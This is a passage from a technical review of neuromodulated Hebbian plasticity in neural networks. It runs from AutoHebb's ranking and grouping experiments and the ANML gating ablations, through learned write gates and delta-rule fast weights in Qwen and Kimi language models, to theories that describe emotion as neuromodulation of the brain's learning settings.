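In the ranking task, each episode had eight items, 20 training trials with neighbouring pairs, and 10 test trials. Errors on pairs missing from training counted three times as much as other errors, so the outer loop favoured networks that could infer the order of new pairs. When Levine and colleagues measured the finished networks, they froze the plastic weights after the training trials so a network could not learn the answers during the test.

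### The smallest network that could rank

To find out how AutoHebb ranks items, Levine and colleagues trained progressively simpler versions until they found the smallest that still worked. It had a single output unit with fixed and plastic weights, and no hidden layers. In these networks, m depended mainly on whether the answer was correct. They therefore replaced the control network with a fixed rule that sets m to 0 after a correct answer and to a constant negative number after a wrong one.

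The result is short enough to write as an ordinary program. Every item starts with a small random rank. To compare two items, the program subtracts the second item's rank from the first's, and chooses the first item if the difference is positive. If the choice is correct, nothing changes. If it is wrong, the program makes two corrections:

first item's rank = old rank − η × difference

second item's rank = old rank + η × difference

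Suppose C belongs above D, but C starts at 0.02 and D at 0.06. The difference C − D is −0.04, so the program wrongly chooses D. With η = 0.7, a value that Levine and colleagues found to work for eight items, C rises to 0.048 and D falls to 0.032. The difference is now 0.016, and the program gets the pair right. Each correction multiplies the difference by 1 − 2η, so a single correction can reverse a wrong order only if η is above 0.5.

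The full program keeps two ranks for each item, one for when it comes first in a pair and one for when it comes second. The two match on average.

The signal m has the same value after every mistake, but a confident mistake causes a larger correction than a narrow one. This is because the correction also depends on the output unit's activity, y, which is the difference between the two ranks. As in Miconi and Kay's network, the third factor only partly determines a weight change.

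In simulations, the simplified network could rank items by updating only the two shown, as long as the number of items stayed below about 1.25 times the length of each item's code. *Betasort*, an earlier ranking algorithm, updates the position of every item on every trial, whether or not it is shown. Jensen, Muñoz and colleagues (2015) proposed it in *Implicit Value Updating Explains Transitive Inference Performance* because models that learn from reward prediction errors routinely fail at transitive inference. The smallest AutoHebb network and the two weaker networks in Miconi and Kay's study did not update items that weren't shown. Linking two lists does require such updates, but the simplified network for that task kept the same fixed rule for m.

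This weakens the case for a self-generated signal in both tasks. The simplified networks would behave identically if a researcher supplied "0 if correct, negative if wrong" from outside. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that the full control network may still do something more useful with the main network's activity. They chose the fixed rule because it was enough to reproduce basic ranking.

### Ranking, grouping and a second signal

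The full networks had several hidden layers of 200 units each. Levine and colleagues trained six networks of each kind and tested them on pairs that had not appeared in the episode's training trials. In the ranking task, they also left out pairs containing the first or last item, which are easier because the first item always wins and the last always loses.

With one modulatory signal, the average ranking score was 0.904, where chance is 0.5. A version with two signals scored 0.986. The second version has two control networks, each with its own signal, and gives each connection a second plastic weight with its own coefficient B. When nothing fades, one trial changes the connection's effective weight by

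(A × η₁ × m₁ + B × η₂ × m₂) × x × y

The second plastic weight adds something only when the two signals differ, because equal signals would act as one signal with a single combined coefficient. With different signals, the control network can vary where learning happens as well as when. A connection with A = 1 and B = 0 changes only in response to the first signal, and one with A = 0 and B = 1 changes only in response to the second. With a single signal, the control network can turn learning up or down, but it can't change how much one connection learns relative to another.

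The grouping task used nine items in three groups of three. In each trial, a network is shown two items and has to classify them as belonging to the same group or different groups. If A goes with B and B goes with C, then A goes with C, even though the network has never been shown A and C together. Before learning anything, the trained networks answered "different" for almost every pair, so Levine and colleagues weighted same-group and different-group pairs equally, which means a network that always answers "different" scores 0.5. AutoHebb scored 0.945 with one signal and 0.933 with two, a difference well within the variation between runs.

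The second signal mattered more when a network had to learn both tasks in one episode. The table gives accuracy at the end of the episode, with a range of two standard errors.

| Order of tasks | Signals | Ranking | Grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking, then grouping | One | 0.700 ± 0.207 | 0.567 ± 0.061 |
| Ranking, then grouping | Two | 0.877 ± 0.009 | 0.772 ± 0.014 |
| Grouping, then ranking | One | 0.637 ± 0.162 | 0.548 ± 0.042 |
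| Grouping, then ranking | Two | 0.888 ± 0.009 | 0.777 ± 0.014 |

The version with two signals was the only system in the comparison that handled both tasks in both orders. It did almost equally well on a task whether it learned that task first or last, so the second task erased very little of the first. Its scores were lower than on the separate tasks, probably because handling both is harder, and having fewer hidden layers may also have contributed. The networks were still weak at grouping, recognising only 61% to 64% of the new same-group pairs.

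The results leave open whether one signal can do this. Levine and colleagues report only three runs with one signal, and the scores vary so much that one of those runs may have done fairly well. Perhaps a second signal mainly makes training more reliable. They didn't analyse what the two signals did, so we don't know whether each came to serve one task, as each of Velez and Clune's two chemical sources served one season.

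The networks got no label telling them which task they were doing, but training for the grouping task included pairs of the same item, which never occur in ranking and so reveal the task. Levine and colleagues removed those pairs for a longer test with random sequences of ten tasks. In that test, a larger AutoHebb network with two signals and slowly fading plastic weights had higher average accuracy than the two alternatives, although its accuracy fell faster as tasks accumulated.

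### One pair, a hundred times

Repetition can damage what a network has learned about a ranking. If every trial with D and E pushes D up and E down, D will eventually pass C, and E will drop below F. Levine and colleagues tested for this by showing D and E to a one-signal network 100 more times after its usual 20 training trials, a kind of repetition it had not encountered during training.

The modulatory signal fell to zero within about 20 repetitions, and accuracy on the other pairs hardly changed. Two comparison networks that learn by gradient descent became much worse at pairs in which D or E appeared with another item, falling to chance or below on some of them.

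The control network has no memory, so it can't count repetitions. Once the answers are consistently correct, the feedback is also the same every time. Only the main network's hidden activity can still change between repetitions, and it changes only because the plastic weights do. The signal therefore falls because of the learning it has allowed. When the signal reaches zero, the plastic weights stop changing, so the hidden activity stays the same and the signal remains at zero as long as the same pair is repeated.

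A schedule could also switch learning off after 20 repetitions, but it would do so whether or not the network had learned the pair. A rule based on mistakes is a stronger alternative. The smallest ranking network stops learning from a pair as soon as it answers correctly, which protects the other ranks too. The full network's signal declined more gradually, which could mean that it depends on how firmly the network has learned the pair. But the published curve is an average over 100 episodes, so the gradual decline might also come from sudden drops at different times in different episodes.

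Because m was 0 during the later repetitions, the equation left the weights unchanged and the repetitions could do no harm. Nobody measured how much harm they would otherwise have done. That would have required holding the signal at its starting value throughout the repetitions.

Levine and colleagues compare this result with animal behaviour. They cite *Transitive inference in humans and rhesus macaques after massed training* (Jensen, Alkan and colleagues, 2017), in which monkeys and people saw the last pair of a seven-item list, F and G, many times before they learned the rest. A simple associative model would give F too high a value because it had been rewarded so often. The people did favour F briefly, but both species learned the whole list. In that experiment, the early repetition could have biased later learning. AutoHebb's network saw the repeated pair after it had learned the list,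 so the risk was that it would lose the order it already knew.

### ANML: gating activity instead of plasticity

The rivals that repetition disrupted included ANML (A Neuromodulated Meta-Learning Algorithm). Like AutoHebb, ANML has a second network that computes control signals, but these act on the main network's activity.

Beaulieu and colleagues built ANML in 2020 to recognise images. A prediction network turns an image into a layer of activities, and a final layer of weights uses these to classify the image. A neuromodulatory network receives the same image and computes a gate between 0 and 1 for each activity. ANML multiplies each activity by its gate before passing the result to the final layer.

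This affects learning because gradient descent changes a final-layer weight in proportion to the activity that passes through it. If an activity is 0.8 and its gate is 0.1, only 0.08 gets through. The connection then contributes a tenth as much to the answer as it would without the gate, and its weight changes by a tenth as much. With a gate of 0, the connection doesn't affect the answer and its weight stays the same.

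Beaulieu and colleagues argue that controlling plasticity alone isn't enough. Their example is an agent with separate networks for playing chess and riding a bicycle. Even if learning one skill never changes the other skill's network, the agent will perform badly when both networks send commands to its muscles at once. Gating activity can prevent interference during action as well as during learning.

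ANML's training used 963 classes of handwritten characters from Omniglot. In each round of the outer loop, the prediction network learned one class from 20 images, shown one at a time. The program then measured the error on that class and on a random sample from all the training classes, and traced the error back through the 20 learning steps to improve both networks' starting weights. This favored starting weights and gates that let the prediction network learn a new class without forgetting the others.

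The test trained ANML on 600 new classes in sequence, with 15 images per class. Each image was used once, for a total of 9,000 updates, and only the final layer could change. Afterwards, ANML correctly classified 63.8% of new images from those classes. OML, the earlier method on which ANML was based, reached 18.2%, or 44.2% when only its final layer could change. When ANML was trained on the same images in mixed order, which avoids most forgetting, it reached 71%, so learning the classes in sequence reduced its accuracy by only about a tenth of that figure.

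In the trained network, the gates cut the share of active units in the gated layer from 53% to 6%, and different images activated different units. A simple classifier that compared images by the activity they produced in that layer was right 57% of the time before gating and 81.1% after.

### ANML without its gates

Beaulieu and colleagues' comparison networks differed from ANML in several ways, so the comparison couldn't show that the gates caused the improvement. In *Reset It and Forget It*, Frati, Traft and colleagues (2023) removed the gating network and retrained the rest. They also tested the effect of resetting a class's final-layer weights to random values just before a training round on that class, a step ANML had taken from OML.

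| | With resetting | Without resetting |
|---|---|---|
| With gates | 67.0% | 41.5% |
| Without gates | 67.6% | 42.2% |

Removing the gates made no difference, but removing the resets lowered the score by about 25 percentage points. Frati and colleagues suggest that repeated resetting trains the earlier layers to produce features from which a fresh set of final weights can learn quickly, as it must in the test. When they let all the weights change during the test, which makes forgetting worse, the network with gates scored 25.3% and the network without them scored 40.3%.

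The trained ANML used its gates, as the improvement from 57% to 81.1% shows, but a network that had never had gates learned to do equally well. In the maze experiments, switching off modulation in a fully evolved network left it worse than networks that had evolved without modulation. A trained network's reliance on its control signal therefore doesn't show that it needed one to solve the task.

### Networks with no modulatory signal

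Levine and colleagues also trained two-factor networks to find out what modulation adds to Hebbian plasticity. In these networks, weight changes depend on the activities of the two connected units but not on a third signal. Their main layers match AutoHebb's, and they receive the feedback as an ordinary input, as the single-neuron bee did.

The network runs twice in each trial. In the first pass, the feedback input is 0 and the network produces its answer. In the second, the feedback input is 1 or −1, and the weights change based on the resulting activities. (Levine and colleagues also describe the feedback as arriving with the next trial's input, which would make the task harder.) One version uses only the Hebbian term, and the other uses all four terms of the rule that Soltoggio used in the maze networks.

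| Network | Ranking | Grouping | New group member |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoHebb, one signal | 0.904 ± 0.053 | 0.945 ± 0.042 | 0.862 ± 0.042 |
| AutoHebb, two signals | 0.986 ± 0.006 | 0.933 ± 0.014 | 0.837 ± 0.011 |
| Two-factor, four terms | 0.878 ± 0.022 | 0.844 ± 0.015 | 0.571 ± 0.008 |
| Two-factor, Hebbian term only | 0.765 ± 0.040 | 0.717 ± 0.050 | 0.542 ± 0.010 |
| ANML | 0.702 ± 0.011 | 0.831 ± 0.005 | 0.736 ± 0.013 |

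The last column comes from a test in which a network that has learned the three groups sees a new item. Four trials show that it belongs with one familiar item, and the network then has to work out how the new item relates to the rest.

On ranking, the better two-factor network did about as well as AutoHebb with one signal, given the variation between runs. AutoHebb was clearly better at grouping, and its lead was much larger with the new item, where the two-factor networks were barely above chance. This suggests that modulation helps most when a network has to learn something new from a few trials without disturbing what it has already learned. The two-factor networks also failed to learn grouping alongside ranking in the two-task test.

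### What the comparison leaves open

Levine and colleagues treat these rivals as equivalent to AutoHebb with parts removed. They conclude that AutoHebb's performance requires Hebbian plasticity, neuromodulation and the outer loop together. But the two-factor networks differ from AutoHebb in more than the missing signal. They receive feedback by another route, process each trial twice and have no control network, so they also have fewer trained weights. The outer loop's learning rate for ranking also differed. Any of these differences could account for part of the performance gap.

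ANML is an even less direct substitute. The comparison uses it as a system with neuromodulation and without Hebbian plasticity, but it learns by gradient descent, its gates act on activity, and its gating network gets no information about whether an answer was right. Frati and colleagues found that ANML's gates made no difference on the task it was built for, so its scores here are weak evidence of the value of modulation.

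Levine and colleagues had a good reason not to fix m at 1. Feedback reaches AutoHebb only through the control network, so with a constant signal the main network would get no information about which answers were right during an episode. Their simplified networks had fewer layers, limited plasticity to fewer layers, or shared a coefficient across connections, but none of these changes isolates the effect of the modulatory signal.

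A cleaner experiment would remove only the activity of the main network's last hidden layer from the control network's inputs. The signal could then take only two values, one after a correct answer and one after a wrong one. If this version did as well as the full one, AutoHebb would need feedback to control its plasticity but would gain nothing from basing the signal on its own activity. Results from the smallest ranking network suggest this would happen for ranking. There is no such evidence for grouping or for sequences of tasks, where modulation seemed to help most.

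Razavi Rohani and colleagues did run a test of this kind on NeuMoSync, the 2026 system whose controller adjusts every neuron separately. They removed the controller and let each neuron learn its own settings by gradient descent, so the settings no longer depended on the current input or the rest of the network. Performance dropped sharply. The type of controller also mattered. On a task that required memorising random labels for images, controllers that applied the same learned function to every neuron reached 63% to 65% accuracy, while one that did not share a function across neurons reached 48%.

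In the full NeuMoSync system, the controller also reduced the influence of the network's most recently learned weights whenever the task changed and errors jumped. This is better evidence that a signal computed from a network's own state can be useful. It doesn't settle whether such a signal would help Hebbian networks such as AutoHebb, because NeuMoSync's weights change by gradient descent and its signals alter how neurons use those weights.

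## Learned write gates in transformers and other sequence models

Several large language models released in 2025 and 2026 rewrite some of their own weights as they read, and compute from each word how strongly to rewrite them. Their formula is close to the three-factor rule. Engineers adopted it mainly because it gives a model a fixed-size memory that needs little compute. The signals in these models are more local than AutoHebb's and receive no feedback about right and wrong answers. A much smaller experiment from 2025 put a rule from plastic-network research directly into a language-model design.

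### A transformer with plastic weights

Most language models are transformers. They process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each layer has an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small feedforward network, which then processes every token separately. Chaudhary (2025), in *Enabling Robust In-Context Memory and Rapid Task Adaptation in Transformers*, gave the feedforward networks plastic weights. The update rule comes from Duan, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Hebbian and Gradient-based Plasticity Enables Robust Memory and Rapid Learning in RNNs*, who had developed it for recurrent networks:

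new H = (1 − η(t)) × H + η(t) × α × x × y

As in Backpropamine, H is the plastic weight and α is a trained coefficient for each connection, but here α scales each change to H instead of H's effect. The network computes η(t) at every step and applies the same value to all its plastic connections. To get this value, it squashes one of its outputs to between 0 and 1 and multiplies the result by 0.2. A cap then lowers η(t) if the products x × y are large across the network as a whole.

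With η(t) = 0.1, H keeps 90% of its old value and gains a tenth of α × x × y. Because the same signal controls both writing and forgetting, the network can't do one without the other. The signal also can't be negative, so it can stop a change but not reverse it.

Chaudhary also tested a second rule from Duan and colleagues, which replaces x × y with a gradient. The network computes an internal error from its own outputs, without seeing the right answer, and each plastic weight changes according to the slope of that error. The table shows results for both rules and an ordinary transformer, averaged over three runs.

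| Task | Hebbian | Gradient-based | No plasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating five symbols after 20 blank steps (share recalled) | 0.727 | 0.745 | 0.721 |
| Recalling the rewards that went with new cues (error) | 0.065 | 0.064 | 0.053 |
| Recognising photographs after one example per class (accuracy) | 31.9% | 27.4% | 28.9% |
| Recognising Omniglot characters after one example per class (accuracy) | 23.7% | 20.1% | 19.2% |
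| Inferring a function from ten examples (error) | 1.546 | 1.589 | 1.997 |

Hebbian plasticity helped most with inferring a function, where it cut the error by 23%, but it made recall of rewards slightly worse. The ordinary transformer may well have done well at recall because attention can look back at the earlier cues. Chaudhary suggests instead that there were few enough associations for the fixed weights to store, but the program generated new cues and rewards for every episode, so the fixed weights couldn't have stored them.

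The image results are weak. Each test had five classes, so guessing gives 20%, and the Omniglot scores barely differ from that. These transformers trained for at most 500 episodes, whereas Miconi and Kay's relational networks trained for 30,000. Duan and colleagues' recurrent networks reached 55.5% on the same photographs with the Hebbian rule. Those networks were better at inferring functions with the gradient-based rule than with the Hebbian one, the reverse of the order in the table.

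In the copying task, the modulatory signal η(t) averaged about 0.0004 with the Hebbian rule and 0.084 with the gradient-based one. Chaudhary concludes that the Hebbian networks opened the gate only in short bursts around important tokens, but the published curves show only averages for each round of training, so they can't show whether η(t) rose at those tokens. The cap could also account for much of the difference, because Hebbian products can be far larger than gradients and would then push η(t) down regardless of the network's output. With the gradient-based rule, most of the averages lie near 0.1, the value of η(t) when the controlling output is zero, so training may have had little effect on the signal.

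When Chaudhary set the maximum of η(t) to 0 in the Hebbian network, accuracy on the photographs fell to 29.6%, about the same as the ordinary transformer's. Chaudhary takes this as evidence that the Hebbian rule depends on adaptive gating. But the plastic weights never change when η(t) is 0, so the test removed plasticity along with the gate. Holding η(t) at a constant positive value would have removed the gate but kept plasticity.

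### From attention to fast weights

The gates in large language models come from a change to the attention step. For each token, an attention layer computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. The layer compares the current token's query with every earlier key, then adds up the values, which hold the content to pass on, giving more weight to those whose keys match well. It therefore has to store every key and value, so its memory grows with the length of the text, and each new token takes longer to process.

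The match between a key k and a query q is their dot product, k · q: multiply the numbers in the same positions and add up the results. Standard attention then applies a function called softmax, which exaggerates the differences between matches and makes them sum to 1. Without softmax, the output is

v₁ × (k₁ · q) + v₂ × (k₂ · q) + …

In this form the layer can combine keys and values before it knows the query. For each token, it multiplies every number in the value by every number in the key and adds the resulting grid of products to a matrix W. Multiplying W by the query gives exactly the same output as the sum above, so the layer can discard the individual keys and values. For a single weight in W, the update is

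change in weight = k × v

where k and v are single numbers from the key and the value. This is the Hebbian rule, with the key as the sending activity and the value as the receiving activity.

In *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) pointed out that Schmidhuber had proposed networks with this design in the early 1990s. In these networks, a slow network, whose weights stay fixed after training, computes changes to the fast weights of another network at every step. Schlag and colleagues include Miconi's plastic networks in the same family.

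W stays the same size however long the text is, which saves memory but limits how much W can hold. Keys interfere unless they are at right angles to one another, and the number of such keys cannot exceed the number of entries in each key. Keys in current models typically have 128 entries, according to *Muir* (2026), while a long document has many thousands of tokens. A layer can store more items than its key length if it only needs to pick the right value from a known set. In *Attention as Conditioning*, Qiao (2025) found that the number of items a memory could identify this way grew nearly as fast as the square of the key length, while the number it could reproduce accurately grew only slightly faster than the key length itself.

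### The delta rule, with one write worked out

The additive update does not depend on what W already contains. Suppose each key has two numbers and each value has one, so W is a pair of weights, both starting at 0. A token arrives with key (0.6, 0.8) and value 2. W becomes 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6), and reading it with the same key gives 1.2 × 0.6 + 1.6 × 0.8 = 2, the correct value. If the same token comes again, W doubles and the reading becomes 4, although the token's value is still 2.

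To correct this, Schlag and colleagues used the delta rule, a formula from 1960 for reducing errors. The layer first reads out the value that W currently gives for the new key, then writes only part of the difference:

change in W = β × (new value − value read out) × key

β is the write strength, a number between 0 and 1 that the layer computes from the current token with trained weights. In the example, repeating the first token now leaves W unchanged, because 2 − 2 = 0.

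Next, a token with the same key has the value 5, and β is 0.5. W changes by 0.5 × 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.9, 1.2), to (2.1, 2.8), and the key now gives 3.5, halfway between the old value and the new one. With β = 1 the new value would have replaced the old one, and with β = 0 the old value would have stayed. The write closes exactly a fraction β of the gap between the values because the key has length 1, which many current models ensure by rescaling their keys. The write also changes the output for other keys that overlap with this one. For example, the key (1, 0) gave 1.2 before the write and gives 2.1 afterwards.

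Gated DeltaNet (2025) adds a second gate, for forgetting. Before each write, it multiplies all of W by a number between 0 and 1 that also depends on the current token. With a forget gate of 0.9, the old reading in the example would fade from 2 to 1.8, and the write would then raise it to 3.4. Unlike the plastic transformer, this layer can control the fading of all of W separately from the write.

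Later designs made the gates more fine-grained. Kimi Delta Attention has a separate forget gate for each number in the key, though *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) notes that a single β still controls the write. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) splits β into an erase gate and a write gate, and *Muir* describes both gates as having a separate value for each channel.

### Beside the three-factor rule

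For a single weight, the two formulas are:

three-factor rule: change = M × η × x × y

delta rule: change = β × k × (v − v̄)

where v̄ is the value read out. β takes the place of M × η, and the key takes the place of the sending unit's activity. The last factor differs. In the delta rule it is an error, so the weight stops changing once the memory is correct, even if β stays high. AutoHebb's modulatory signal fell to zero when the same pair kept coming up, but a delta-rule layer can get the same protection without changing its gate at all.

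Qiao shows that the delta rule is mathematically identical to the Rescorla–Wagner model, a 1972 theory of how animals learn that one event predicts another. The theory explains blocking, in which an animal that already knows a tone predicts food learns little about a light later presented with the tone, because the tone's prediction leaves no error to correct. Small trained networks showed the same kind of competition between cues with the delta rule but not with additive updates. In this comparison, β corresponds to how noticeable the cue is and how strong the outcome is, and the error term corresponds to surprise. The surprise is only about the memory's contents, since the network itself generated both the key and the value.

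β also has no negative range, so it can't turn a correction into its opposite. In newer versions it can reach 2, which makes the write overshoot. If W holds 1 for some key and the new value is 0, a β of 2 changes the reading to −1, and another such write changes it back to 1. A layer can use this to keep track of whether it has seen an odd or an even number of some token. As Irie and Gershman (2025), in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, explain, models that only add and fade can't do this reliably.

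The gates have no dedicated input for reward or feedback, whereas Miconi and Kay's networks received an explicit signal after every answer. Above the first layer, the current token's representation contains information about the earlier text, so β can depend on context. Ordinary text also provides some feedback, since each new token shows whether the model's last prediction was right. A gate could in principle respond to a wrong prediction, but only if other parts of the network detected the error and passed that information to the gate.

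Each attention layer has several heads, which are parallel copies of the mechanism. Every head has its own W and β, so no single value reaches the whole model. One head can overwrite its memory at a token where another leaves its memory unchanged. In this respect the gates are more like the separate modulatory inputs in Soltoggio's maze networks than the single signal that Miconi and Kay decoded.

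The fast weights also have a narrower role than the plastic weights in a maze task. They replace attention, so the model needs them to predict the next token even when there is nothing new to learn. The layer reads W immediately after writing to it, so β affects the current output as well as later ones. W normally starts at zero for each new text, as Backpropamine's plastic weights do for each episode, and whatever the model has stored there is lost when the context ends.

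### Which released models use them

Models in Alibaba's Qwen series have used Gated DeltaNet since Qwen3-Next in 2025. Qwen3-Next has three layers of Gated DeltaNet for every layer of ordinary attention, according to Hugging Face's *Qwen3.5*. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) lists the same combination in Qwen3.5, 3.6 and 3.8.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI developed Kimi Delta Attention. *Kimi Linear* (Du, 2025) reports that a 48-billion-parameter model with these layers outperformed an identically trained model with full attention on every task tested. It also needed up to 75% less memory for stored keys and values, and produced text up to six times as fast with a million-token context. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 still used another kind of attention in early 2026, but Tan and colleagues list Kimi Delta Attention in its successor, Kimi K3.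 K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to 机器之心's *Kimi K3竟是GPT-2的22580倍，博主「肝」48小时发现：七年进化大模型不只是参数暴涨* (2026), so learned write gates are now used in a model about 100,000 times the size of Backpropamine's larger language network.

*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes another developer's model that combines the same layer with full attention, again in a three-to-one ratio. In preliminary tests on models with 5 to 15 billion parameters, replacing Gated DeltaNet with Kimi Delta Attention raised mathematics scores by about 2 to 6 percentage points. The two differ mainly in how finely they control forgetting, so this result suggests that one forget gate per head was too coarse. In preliminary runs by Miconi and colleagues, by contrast, a separate modulatory signal for every unit worked worse than one per layer.

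All these models keep some ordinary attention because it is still much better at retrieving exact details from a text. Many other models don't use fast weights. Tan and colleagues describe how recent DeepSeek, MiniMax and LongCat models save computation by having each token attend to only a selection of what the model has stored about the earlier text. DeepSeek-V4 also compresses this stored information by merging neighbouring tokens into shared entries.

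Fast weights don't always come with a learned write gate. Raschka's *hybrid attention* contrasts Qwen3.5 with Ling 2.5, which uses Lightning Attention. In the version Tan and colleagues describe, the memory fades at a rate that is fixed after training and doesn't depend on the text, so the rate is much closer to a scheduled hyperparameter than to a learned gate. Tan and colleagues could classify only models with published designs, so we can't tell from their survey how common either kind of layer is in closed models.

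### Models that go further

Titans, a design from late 2024, treats writing to memory as a small learning problem that the model solves while it reads. Irie and Gershman explain that it uses an optimiser to reduce a measure of the memory's error, instead of applying one fixed update formula. It also has momentum, so part of each change carries over to the next step, and a surprising token can keep changing the memory after the model has read past it. If a surprising token changes a weight by 1 and half of that carries over, the weight changes by another 0.5 at the next token, even if the memory already handles that token perfectly.

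That brings Titans somewhat closer to a lasting state than Gated DeltaNet, whose gates depend only on the current token's representation. But as Qiao points out, the gates in Titans are still functions of the current token. Titans carries recent surprise forward in its weight changes and keeps no separate record of which cues have proved unreliable.

Qiao built a delta-rule layer that does keep a running record of past errors for each feature of the keys, and uses it to adjust β. The design follows a 1980 theory by Pearce and Hall, in which animals pay more attention to cues whose outcomes have been hard to predict. As predicted, the layer learned faster about cues with changeable outcomes than about equally familiar cues with stable ones, but it was no more accurate, even on tasks designed to benefit from this faster learning.

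In most of these models, the weights that compute the learning rate β stay fixed after training, but a network can also modify these weights. *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself* (2022) merges the slow and fast networks into a single matrix that rewrites itself, including the weights that produce its keys, values and learning rates. This makes the network more flexible, but Irie and Gershman note that training becomes inefficient because the model can no longer process many tokens at once.

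The Qwen and Kimi models use the simpler gated delta rule instead of either approach. Other released models may use Titans or a successor. Tan and colleagues include one version of Titans among research designs, but mostly exclude learning at run time from their classification.

### Learning rate or neuromodulator

Duan and colleagues compare their signal, a self-generated η(t), with neuromodulation. They say it is well motivated by biology because dopamine modulates plasticity, and that a single global value is reasonable because of volume transmission. Chaudhary keeps their terminology and calls η(t) a neuromodulation factor.

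Fast-weight researchers mostly describe the gate as part of a learning algorithm. Schlag and colleagues call β a write strength and a dynamic learning rate. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) uses "in-context learning rate" for a similar quantity in RWKV-7, which also uses a form of the delta rule.

Irie and Gershman propose a biological counterpart inside the synapse. In their proposal, the fast weights correspond to the number and conductance of one type of receptor, and the value corresponds to the calcium that enters the receiving neuron through another type. The delta rule's subtraction corresponds to a calcium threshold, above which the connection strengthens and below which it weakens. This account, which they call "necessarily speculative", gives no role to neuromodulators. Calcium in one neuron is also a far more local signal than dopamine, which is broadcast,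 so it is a better analogy for a gate that controls a single head.

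## Why emotion has been described as modulation of a whole system

Whether a network's control signal resembles emotion depends on what emotion is, and theorists disagree. Some describe emotion as a broad change in how a brain or mind operates, which makes a comparison with modulatory signals natural. Others think such a change is at most one part of emotion, and that emotion also requires a judgement about events or an awareness of oneself.

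### Emotion and the settings of learning

According to *Metalearning, Neuromodulation and Emotion* (Doya, 1999), most robots that could learn worked only in laboratories, because a human expert had to tune settings such as the learning rate for each task, usually by trial and error. Animals adapt to new surroundings without an expert, so their brains presumably adjust these settings themselves. Doya proposed that four neuromodulators are involved in this adjustment.

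The proposal uses the standard theory of reinforcement learning, in which an agent estimates the value of each situation, meaning how much reward it can expect from there on. After an action, the agent computes how much better or worse things went than it had estimated:

δ = reward + γ × value of new situation − value of old situation

new estimate for old situation = old estimate + α × δ

α is the learning rate, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. Suppose the old situation had an estimated value of 2, and the agent receives a reward of 1 and reaches a situation worth 3. With γ = 0.9, δ is 1 + 2.7 − 2 = 1.7, and a learning rate of 0.1 raises the estimate to 2.17. If future rewards count less, with γ = 0.4, δ is only 0.2 and the estimate rises to 2.02.

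Another setting, β, controls how consistently the agent picks the action that looks best. (It is unrelated to the delta rule's write strength, also written β.) If one of two actions looks better by 1, the agent chooses it 73% of the time at β = 1 and 99% at β = 5.

In Doya's mapping, dopamine carries δ, serotonin sets γ, noradrenaline sets β and acetylcholine sets α. Doya developed the same mapping in a longer article in 2002.

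*Chapter 9. Meta-Learning*, a textbook chapter from the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology, explains why the choice of α matters. To average over roughly the last N experiences, a learner needs a rate of about 1/N. If the world never changes, a good choice is 1 for the first experience, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on, which weights every experience equally. The learner can follow this schedule without monitoring anything. But after a hundred experiences the rate has fallen to 0.01, so if the world then changes, each new experience closes only 1% of the gap between the old estimate and the new facts. A learner in a changing world needs some way to raise the rate again when necessary.

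The mapping also separates the direction of learning from its speed, which the modulatory signal M combines. δ determines the direction because it has a sign, while α determines only the speed.

Later experiments support parts of the mapping. Serotonin neurons fire more while rats wait for food or water, and activating those neurons makes animals more willing to wait, as one would expect if serotonin raised γ. The recordings by Zhang and colleagues, which linked acetylcholine to the speed of learning, fit its proposed role in setting α.

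But the chemicals' roles overlap more than the mapping suggests. OIST also describes a 2021 model in which serotonin affects the learning rate by tracking recent prediction errors. Drugs that act on dopamine and noradrenaline can affect the learning rate too. *Methamphetamine-induced adaptation of learning rate dynamics depend on baseline performance* reports that methamphetamine reduced how much a surprising outcome changed the learning rate for the next outcome.

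Doya's 1999 text discusses emotion only in its last paragraph. Neuroscientists had mostly studied emotions as emergency programs for behaviour, such as escaping or freezing. Doya thought their influence on learning was also very important, because many affective and mental disorders arise when learning systems run out of control. Doya suggested treating emotion as the system that adjusts the settings of learning. This is more a suggestion for research than a theory of emotion, since it doesn't specify which settings would make an animal afraid and which would make it angry.

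### Emotional states as patterns of neuromodulation

The neuroscientist Jean-Marc Fellous made a more detailed proposal in the same year, in *The Neuromodulatory Basis of Emotion* (1999). He pointed out that every brain region linked to emotion also has other functions. The hypothalamus controls hormones and bodily functions, the amygdala detects signs of danger, and the prefrontal cortex plans. Fellous therefore identified the emotional state with a pattern of neuromodulation across many regions, rather than with activity in a special emotion centre. The same region can take part in calm or anxious planning, depending on how neuromodulators have altered its neurons.

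Some of the evidence comes from memory experiments in which rats learn to avoid an action that led to an unpleasant outcome. When researchers blocked certain noradrenaline receptors in the amygdala after training, the rats later remembered less. The size of the effect depended on the dose and on how soon after training researchers injected the drug, and injecting noradrenaline as well reversed it. Drugs that activate opioid receptors in the amygdala also weakened the memory. The studies that Fellous reviews suggest that other regions store the memory and that the amygdala adjusts how strongly they store it.

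The rat received the injection after training had ended, but its chemical state afterwards still affected how much of the experience lasted. This is close to what a modulatory signal does in an artificial network. In Fellous's theory, however, changes to memory are only one effect of an emotional state, which can also alter reflexes, attention, planning and bodily functions, each to the extent that its circuits respond to neuromodulators.

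Fellous (2004), in *From Human Emotions to Robot Emotions*, added that one of the main functions of emotions is "multi-level communication of simplified but high impact information". A scream doesn't reveal what caused the alarm, but it can change what everyone nearby does next. Similarly, noradrenaline released across the brain has a large effect but carries no details about the danger.

The pattern of neuromodulation has many dimensions, one for each type of receptor. Fellous describes recognisable emotions such as fear as attractors, which are patterns that the brain tends to settle into and stay in for a while. Neuromodulators act over periods from milliseconds to hours or possibly days, so an emotion can last much longer than the event that set it off. The activity of neurons affects the release of neuromodulators, which in turn affect the activity of neurons.

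By this standard, a network with one modulatory number has a very simple emotional state, if it has one at all. Fellous does not think that emotions need biological tissue. A robot could have emotions that do the job of an animal's, just as an artificial heart can do the job of a natural one. But a robot with separate programs for saving energy, making facial expressions and adapting to context would have only a set of engineering tricks. Designing an emotional system would start with making those functions interact.

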